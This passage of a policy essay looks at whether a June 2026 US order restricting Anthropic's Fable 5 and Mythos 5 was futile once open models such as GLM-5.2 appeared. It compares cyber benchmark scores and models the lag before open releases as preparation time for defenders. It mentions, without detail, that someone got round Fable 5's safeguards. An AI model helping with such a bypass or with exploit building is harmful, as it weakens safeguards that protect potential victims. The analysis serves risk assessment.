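Developers of closed models make such comparisons too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the risks of Fable 5, with its safeguards, as "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". Reflection AI rated its open-weight model Beam by comparing it with similar open models. Each comparison may be accurate, but if every developer uses the others as its baseline, nobody checks whether their models together have become too dangerous.

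### The June 2026 restriction and GLM-5.2

Comparison with other models also mattered in the case of the US order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, but understood that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the method, which uncovered a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that the method gave attackers no new ability, because other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to argue this, although by its account the government had offered only verbal evidence.

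GLM-5.2 came out within days of the order, which made the restriction look futile. *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026) dates its launch to Saturday 13 June, when only subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could use it. CAISI dates the release of the weights to 16 June, four days after the order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The restriction and the public weights therefore overlapped for two weeks. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

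Lambert thought Z.ai had chosen the unusual weekend launch to take advantage of people seeing Anthropic as hostile to open science. The order may have affected the launch date, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes a long time to train, so it would have existed without the order.

Whether GLM-5.2 undermined the restriction depends on how close it was to the models Anthropic had switched off. CAISI's comparison included Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview, but not Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

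| CAISI test (percent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Difficult security puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 was a close substitute for any of these models on science questions, but not for security work, where Mythos Preview had about three times the odds of solving a puzzle and scored far higher at building exploits. If Anthropic was right that the bypass exposed only minor abilities, the order prevented very little, even before GLM-5.2 was released. If the bypass gave access to much more of Fable 5's ability, GLM-5.2 didn't replace it.

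Uren nevertheless argued two weeks after the order that open models had made the debate over Mythos moot. He is probably right about routine hacking. He thought the man who broke into 14 companies could by then have automated his attacks just as well with the open model Qwen 3.6. But he also cites an evaluation in which another open model, Kimi 2.5, was worse than leading closed models at finding and exploiting flaws, and Mythos raised concern because it was so good at those tasks.

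The futility argument became stronger at the end of August with the release of GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. The same order issued in September would have kept less from attackers than the June order did.

### The lag as preparation time

When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, defenders usually have some months before an open model matches it. If they use that time well, the same open release adds less risk when it comes. Suppose that an open model would add 400 break-ins a year if it came out on the same day as the closed one. Each month, defenders use the closed model to remove a share f of the weaknesses that the open model could exploit. After a lag of L months, the release adds

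$$\Delta R(L) = 400 \times (1 - f)^L$$

break-ins a year. With a lag of five months, that is about 131 if defenders remove 20 percent a month, and about 343 if they remove 3 percent.

A shorter lag also harms quick defenders more than slow ones. If the lag falls from eight months to five, roughly the change that AISI measured for cyber abilities, the added break-ins nearly double from 67 to 131 when defenders remove 20 percent a month. At 3 percent, they rise only from 313 to 343, because slow defenders would have achieved little in the extra three months.

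Tse and colleagues would set their thresholds by comparing the danger that a release creates with society's ability to withstand it at that moment, so a model could be too dangerous to publish in June and acceptable in December. This gives developers a reason to wait and governments a way to make later releases safer without banning them. But a developer can't assume that defenders are ready just because time has passed. It would need evidence, such as how many of the flaws found by the closed model had been fixed by software makers, and how many users had installed the fixes.

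The company that makes the closed model also decides who can prepare. Large software makers in a programme like Project Glasswing may get months of access, while a small hospital gets none and depends on others for fixes. Preparation helps much less against pandemics and fake intimate images than against cyberattacks.

Restrictions on closed models can waste the time defenders have before open models catch up. From 12 June to 1 July, an order left most defenders without access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, although Anthropic's other models stayed available. Those 19 days are about an eighth of a five-month lag, and the order did not slow the developers of open models.
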